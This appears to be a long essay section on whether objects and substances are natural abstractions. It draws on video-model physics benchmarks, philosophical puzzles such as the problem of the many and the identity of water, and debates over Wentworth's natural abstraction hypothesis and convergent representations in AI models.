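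*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected unclear prompts, removed irrelevant movements from the reference videos and changed how the score is calculated. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) used the revised benchmark to test video models, including Nano 16B, with an added component meant to improve their physical predictions. The table combines the results, though the two teams did not use identical prompts.

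| Model | What it was given besides text | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano 16B with the added component | Short video | 45.1 |
| Nano 16B with the added component | One image | 43.6 |
| Grok Imagine Video | One image | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | One image | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | One image | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | One image | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | One image | 26.5 |
| P-Video | One image | 25.3 |

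These totals mostly reflect how well the models handle solids. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, 38 of the 66 experiments are about solid mechanics and 15 are about fluids. The rest involve optics, heat or magnetism.

### Are liquids harder than solids?

Motamed and colleagues found that scores varied between these categories, but none was close to solved. Their illustrative examples don't suggest that liquids are always harder. VideoPoet produced a plausible video of paint smearing on glass, and Runway Gen 3 did the same for red liquid pouring over a rubber duck. Both models failed to show a ball falling into a crate or a knife cutting a tangerine.

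A fair comparison of fluid and solid scenes has to allow for how much each scene varies by chance. Suppose the moving areas in two real recordings of a splash overlap by 40 percent, while those in two recordings of falling dominoes overlap by 80 percent. If a model's video overlaps with the real one by 20 percent in each case, the model has achieved half of what is possible for the splash but only a quarter for the dominoes. The original Physics-IQ score adds up the overlaps before dividing, which gives 40/120, or 33 percent. The verified version divides first and then averages, which gives 37.5 percent and allows for the chance variation in each scene.

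Other differences between scenes could still affect the scores. The benchmark detects motion from changes in pixels, so clear water may seem to move less than dyed water. Unwanted camera movement can also have a large effect. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera moved less. A ten-point gap between liquids and solids could therefore have little to do with the materials.

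*PhyGround* (2026) scores video models separately on different physical laws. The two hardest were momentum and collision, which both concern solid bodies. The rankings also changed with the material. Wan 2.2 led on solid bodies overall, while Google's Veo 3.1 led on all three groups of fluid laws. LTX-2 came last at keeping solid bodies from passing through one another but was competitive on fluids. Skill with solids therefore seems partly separate from skill with liquids, although differences in training videos could also produce this pattern.

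Veo 3.1 clearly led in showing how liquids flow and interact with solids, but it almost tied with another model on keeping the amount of liquid constant. In the example of a cup of water poured into two glasses, it remained the same water over time because its total volume stayed the same. A model can apparently improve at showing how water moves without improving equally at keeping its volume constant.

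*LikePhys* (2025) controls for the difficulty of a scene by using pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey physics. It checks whether a model treats the valid one as more likely. Both videos in a pair have the same lighting, colours and setting, so a model can't do well just because water is easy to draw. The 12 scenarios include five with rigid bodies, two with cloth and three with fluids, and the errors may not be equally obvious in all of them. A ball that passes through another ball is easier to spot than a river whose current is slightly wrong.

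Rädsch and colleagues describe a benchmark called Morpheus, which checks whether generated videos conserve quantities such as energy. It can't test splashes or flowing water because it needs objects with clear paths to measure. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) does include fluids, along with surface tension and changes of state, among its 40 controlled tasks. Performance across the eight models it tested varied substantially between kinds of physics, and videos that looked smooth from frame to frame often failed physical measurements.

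There is no good evidence that liquids are harder for video models than solids are. *PhyGround* offers some evidence of the opposite, since the models did worst on colliding solids.

### Testing for separate kinds inside a video model

Even a clear difference in scores wouldn't show that a video model treats things and stuff as two kinds. The model might have seen more videos of blocks than of sand. Question-answering tests have the same limitation, including *ContPhy* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning about continuous matter in videos. Researchers would need to examine the model's internal activity, as neuroscientists examine brain scans.

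Researchers could show a model videos of rigid blocks and water, train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish the two, and then test the classifier on cloth and sand without further training. As in the brain-imaging study, grouping cloth with blocks would suggest that the model sorts materials by cohesion, not rigidity.

The materials would have to look alike, or the classifier might rely on transparency or shine. The matching blue water and blue resin that Hespos's team showed to infants would be a good example to follow. A series of materials from runny to solid, like the one suggested for brain scans, could test the graded view.

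A classifier that could tell blocks from water using the model's internal activity would show only that the activity contains this information. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by shifting the activity along the direction that separates blocks from water and seeing whether a block in the generated video begins to pour.

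## Do the hard cases show that objects are not natural abstractions?

Particle models can predict how matter moves without dividing it into objects, so successful prediction doesn't show that the divisions people make exist in the world itself. Philosophers have another reason to doubt that they do, because even in a clear sky, nobody can say exactly which droplets belong to a cloud. If nothing in the world determines where objects end, it may seem that they can't be natural abstractions.

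### One cloud, many clouds or none

The philosopher Peter Unger published the "problem of the many" in 1980. The droplets of a cloud thin out gradually towards its edge, so many different sets of droplets have an equally good claim to be the cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* sets out the difficulty as a group of claims that each seem true but can't all be. In simplified form, they are:

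1. There is at least one cloud in the sky.
2. There is at most one cloud in the sky.
3. The droplets in each of these sets make up an object.
4. Different sets make up different objects.
5. If two different objects are both clouds, there are at least two clouds.
6. If one of these sets makes up a cloud, so does every other.
7. Every cloud is made up of a set of droplets.

Some set of droplets makes up a cloud (claims 1 and 7). Another set that is an equally good candidate makes up an object too (claim 3). That object is different from the first cloud (claim 4), and it is also a cloud (claim 6). There are therefore at least two clouds (claim 5), which contradicts claim 2.

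The argument can produce far more than two candidates for the cloud. If there are 40 doubtful droplets at the edge, and any 20 of them could belong to the cloud, there are about 138 billion candidates, all with the same number of droplets. Unger emphasizes in *The Mental Problems of the Many* that such candidates can be exact equals. If one includes a droplet on the far left and another includes a droplet on the far right instead, they can have the same mass and volume.

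Most replies give up one of the seven claims. Unger originally gave up the first and concluded that there are no clouds. He also argued against the existence of rocks, desks and people, but later treated his own existence as undeniable. In the later essay, he suggested that for clouds and bodies the problem may be little more than a choice of words, but he still found it incredible that billions of minds might be sitting in one chair, thinking the same thoughts.

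Other philosophers give up claim 2 and accept that there are many clouds. They point out that people usually count only what matters at the moment, as when someone says "there's no beer" although the shops are full of it. Openshaw's *Thinking about Many* defends such a view and argues that people can still think about one particular cup among its many near-duplicates.

Ned Markosian rejected claim 3. On his view, only one of the sets makes up anything, and no deeper fact explains why it is that one. Terence Horgan found it incredible that explanation could end in many unconnected facts like this one.

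E. J. Lowe and Mark Johnston instead distinguish a cloud from the droplets that make it up at a given moment. A cloud can survive losing half its droplets as rain, but that collection of droplets can't. This fits well with the way clouds gain and lose droplets over time. But David Lewis, in *Many, but almost one* (1999), objected that the collections are too much like the thing they make up. For example, the matter that makes up a cat is cat-shaped and purrs, so it is hard to deny that it is a cat. Lowe replied that being a cat may also depend on a thing's history.

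Peter van Inwagen's reply is the closest to the graded view. On his account, something can be part of a whole to a degree, such as 0.7. He applied this to living things and didn't think clouds exist, but the idea would suit a cloud's outer droplets. It doesn't solve the counting problem, though. Hud Hudson pointed out that if each droplet can belong to any degree between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many candidates instead of a large finite number.

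### Lewis's two solutions

Lewis's first solution is that people have never decided exactly what "cloud" refers to. Every reasonable way of deciding picks out just one of the candidates, so "there is one cloud" is true whichever way we choose. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. In Lewis's example, someone can truthfully say that a famous architect designed Fred's house without deciding whether "house" includes the attached garage, as long as the statement is true either way.

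Under this method, it is true that there is a cloud, but we cannot truly say of any particular set of droplets that it is the cloud. Lewis accepts this odd consequence and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

On the second solution, all the candidates are clouds, but they overlap almost completely. Lewis argues that we often count things as one when they are almost identical, or identical in the part that matters. For example, someone who crosses two roads where they have merged has only one road to cross. Lewis wanted to combine the two solutions, but López de Sa rejects the first and defends the second in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014).

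Neither solution works for every cloud. Lewis concedes that Fred's house with the garage and the house without it aren't almost identical, and many clouds are more like the house than like Unger's example. DeWitt and colleagues found that changing the brightness threshold can remove most of the cloud in an image. Supervaluation doesn't help when a thin bridge joins two thick patches, because some reasonable thresholds give one cloud and others give two. "There is exactly one cloud" is then neither true nor false, which seems a fair description of such a sky.

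### Stones, cats and heaps

The problem of the many also applies to ordinary objects. Lewis describes a rusty nail with no clear line between rust that is part of the nail and rust that only rests on it. P. T. Geach uses a cat called Tibbles. If Tibbles has 1,000 loose hairs, each of which may or may not still be part of the cat, the number of candidate cats has 302 digits. A weathered stone with loose grains on its surface raises the same problem.

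So vague edges alone don't separate clouds and flocks from ordinary objects. How much the candidates differ matters more. If a one-kilogram stone has a gram of loose grit on it, the candidates differ in mass by at most 0.1 percent, and all of them follow nearly the same path when someone throws the stone. We can therefore summarize the stone's motion without settling which grains belong to the stone.

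The same is true of the cloud in Unger's example. A cubic kilometre of cloud with 100 droplets per cubic centimetre contains 10¹⁷ droplets, so a dispute over a million of them affects about one part in a hundred billion. Lewis thinks some things are naturally better candidates than others for our words to refer to, but that "no handy joint in nature" picks out one of the almost identical cats. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require such a joint. A cat can be a more natural unit than half a cat plus part of the mat, even if no particular number of hairs is more natural than another.

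The ancient paradox of the heap is a different puzzle. If 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap too. Supervaluationists reply that wherever we draw the line, some removal must turn a heap into a non-heap, although no particular removal definitely does. Epistemicists think that there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is.

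The sorites paradox provides little evidence for the graded view, because it also arises for words such as "tall" and "bald". The graded view is about physical differences in how well things hold together. Damp sand would still hold together better than dry sand even if everyone agreed that a heap needs at least 100 grains.

### Bathing in the same water

A river, like a cloud over a mountain, can persist while its material changes. Heraclitus is famous for the idea that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the water keeps flowing. W. V. O. Quine replied in *Word and Object* that part of what distinguishes a river from the water in it is that we can step into the same river twice (quoted in the blog post *Identity*, 2019).

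Helen Cartwright's *Heraclitus and the Bath Water* (1965) is about what it means for the water itself to be the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012), Cartwright noticed that "some" can do for mass nouns what "a" does for count nouns. We can say that Heraclitus bathed in some water yesterday and bathed in it again today. "It" refers to particular water, even though the sentence doesn't mention a pool, a tubful or anything else we could count. Cartwright's technical term for particular water like this was a "quantity". In this sense, two full baths contain different quantities of water even if they contain the same amount.

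Stuff can remain the same stuff without holding together. If someone spills wine on the floor in seven pools and the pools then merge, the same wine is still there. One explanation is that it has all the same parts. But requiring all the same parts may be too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Mereological Essentialism for Masses* explains. Henry Laycock argues that the ice in a drink can lose parts by melting and still be the same ice.

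Cartwright's distinction exposes a gap in the earlier treatment of water poured from a cup into two glasses, which relied on the total volume. If somebody secretly replaced the water with an equal volume from the tap, the total would not change. The swap could be detected if only one of the two lots of water contained a dye or a poison. Without some such difference, whether this is the same water has no effect on anything far away, so a summary made for prediction can leave that out, although someone might still care for other reasons, such as a priest who had blessed the original water.

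### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when different learners use the same abstractions, this is almost entirely because the learners are alike. They may have similar senses, surroundings, mental limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera. A tarantula wouldn't acquire the concept "Bulgaria" even if it lived among Bulgarians.

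To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a hypothetical game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each randomly black or white at the start. A player can move a cursor and flip the pixel beneath it. One system gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another gets a point for each black pixel in the central four-by-four square and each white pixel in the surrounding rim. If both must use short programs, the first will probably develop concepts for the two halves, and the second for the centre and the rim. A perfect board for the first system would earn the second only 18 points out of 36, the same as a random board earns on average.

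This game is a poor model of physical matter because the colour of one pixel provides no information about any other, so the board itself contains nothing for a learner to summarize. One commenter made the related point that the halves and the rim belong to the scoring rules, not to the board. Pushing one end of a stone, by contrast, moves the other end, whatever the observer wants. The game shows that goals can produce categories where the world has none, but not that goals override the structure the world does have.

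Gas pressure is a harder test. A critic asked Wentworth why pressure would be useful to someone who cared only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth replied that collisions soon make that position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements, so pressure, temperature and volume would still contain nearly all the information the observer could use. Wentworth agreed with the critic's response that this depends on what the observer can measure, so observers with different senses might need different summaries.

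This concession matters, but Wentworth expects capable learners to overcome the limits of their senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they have built instruments to detect them and found both concepts useful. Goals may also matter less for capable learners. A player who won't find out how to win until late in the game still has reason to gather resources and information useful for many possible goals.

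In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth wrote that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. In his view, limited learners use some of them, and highly capable, general learners can use nearly all of them. A learner could manage without them, but only with vastly more computation or data. Wentworth would consider the hypothesis false if capable learners in the same environment used different abstractions because they had different goals.

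Clouds are hard to describe as "discrete" because researchers can raise the optical-depth threshold by any amount, however small, and get a slightly different set of candidate clouds. If no threshold stands out, individual clouds aren't a discrete set of natural abstractions. But the amount of water at each place might still be a natural abstraction, as might the roughness of cloud edges, which barely changes with the threshold. Clouds may therefore have natural summaries without dividing naturally into objects.

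Wentworth accepts that purposes influence which objects people notice. One person may follow a flower, another its petals and a third its cells, though none of them can keep track of a random cubic metre of air. Wentworth also allows that a culture might have a word for the north half of a flower if the amount of sun it got carried useful information. On this account, an observer's purposes determine which distant things they want to predict, but which boundaries help them do so depends on the world. Purposes therefore have more influence than they would if people only picked objects from a fixed list, but some boundaries are still better than others.

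### A hawk, a radar operator and a starling

Suppose a radar operator, a hawk and a starling in the flock are all following the same flock of 1,000 starlings. The operator wants to know whether it will cross a runway in the next minute, so the flock's position, heading and width are enough. The hawk wants to catch a bird, so it needs to find gaps and stragglers. The starling needs to follow about seven neighbours. Each needs a different summary of the flock, as *Abstractions are not Natural* would predict.

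However, each observer can choose a bad summary. Imagine that this flock is flying east at 10 metres per second while a second flock of the same size flies west at the same speed. If the operator treats them as one flock, its average velocity is zero, so the operator will predict that it stays where it is. But after a minute, each flock will be 600 metres from where it started. That grouping would be no better for the hawk. And if the operator wanted to predict which bird the hawk would attack, they would need something like the hawk's summary.

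Needing different summaries in different regimes doesn't mean there is no fact about which summary is good. The starling deals with a few metres and fractions of a second, while the operator deals with a whole flock over a minute, so they need different summaries. There would be no fact about which summary is good only if observers who wanted to predict the same thing, over the same time and with the same measurements, did equally well with any grouping. The two flocks flying apart show that some groupings predict better than others.

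There may still be ties. If one starling is 50 metres from the centre of the flock, leaving it out moves the calculated centre by only 5 centimetres, so the operator can include it or not. This is the problem of the many again, but here it's harmless. The straggler matters much more to the hawk, but the hawk needs to know how far the bird is from the others, not whether it still belongs to the flock.

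The observer's instruments can cause a more serious error. A radar beam one degree wide is about 175 metres across at a distance of 10 kilometres, so two flocks flying side by side 100 metres apart could appear as one. At 2 kilometres the beam is only 35 metres across, and the operator could tell them apart. A better view corrects the mistake, which is the kind of improvement Wentworth expects from more capable learners.

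### Do models agree only because they share human data?

If abstractions are natural, separately trained AI models should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

A critic of this idea offered a simpler explanation in 2026, which is that the models learn from photographs, text and code that people made, mostly about things on a human scale. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people designed the instruments that produce them and decided what to record. The critic also warned against generalizing from simple features. Different vision networks learn to detect edges partly because this is an efficient way to encode small patches of an image,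 so this similarity doesn't show that they will represent dogs or trees in the same way.

A model trained on people's photographs and labels could favour cohesive bodies because people do. Photographers tend to put a cup in the middle of the picture, and annotators often label water as background. This is a strong objection to using today's models as evidence that objects are natural abstractions.

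But shared data and a shared world can be compatible explanations. Photographs show stones in one piece because stones stay in one piece. A better test would be to train models on data that nobody had framed around objects, such as raw weather-radar records or simulated fluids, and check whether they still made similar divisions. Animals offer some independent evidence, since hawks learn about flocks without human data. But hawks also have eyes and live among things of roughly human size, so they can't show what a learner at a very different scale would do.

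The critic also questions whether physics provides a single set of natural summaries. To characterize a gas by its temperature, physicists must choose how coarsely to describe its molecules. To explain why heat flows in only one direction, they also need an assumption about the early state of the universe. The critic sees physics as a patchwork of theories that work at different scales and don't fit together smoothly.

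If different descriptions work in different regimes, we shouldn't expect one list of objects to work at every scale. But within each regime, some descriptions can still be better than others. The inertial number, for example, predicts how sand will behave whatever anyone wants the sand for. So this variation is better evidence that the best description depends on the regime than that it depends entirely on the observer's purposes.

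### What would refute one version of the hypothesis?

For Wentworth and Lorell, a refutation would be a kind of structure that is natural in fluid flow but fits no type of human concept. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, those types correspond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases built from them. A structure that merely lacked a name wouldn't count, because people could name it.

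They consider two ways this version could fail. People might lack a whole type of concept that is useful for describing the world, but Wentworth doubts this because evolution should have favoured minds that could use it. Or people might already think with concepts they can't express in language, which Wentworth also doubts because people have put so much effort into describing their thoughts. The evolutionary argument seems weaker for fluids than for stones and predators. Our ancestors needed to cross rivers and find water, but had little to gain from understanding the fine structure of turbulence.

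The proposed refutation also needs a limit on what counts as a short phrase, because a phrase of any length could describe almost any structure that scientists can define. The boundaries that oceanographers find in currents are unfamiliar to most people, but "a line that drifting water hardly crosses for three days" describes one well enough. The pattern in the starling flocks over Rome is also easy to describe, as two large groups drifting in opposite directions relative to the flock's average motion.

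A commenter on the essay imagined a language called "Lyapunese", which marks every noun and adjective with how long it is likely to stay accurate. This would suit silicone putty, which can bounce like a ball but flattens into a puddle within an hour. English has no such marker, but an English speaker can say "a ten-second eddy", so Lyapunese wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. To look for a real exception, researchers could train a neural network to summarize a simulated flow in a few numbers and see whether anyone could explain in a sentence what each number measured.
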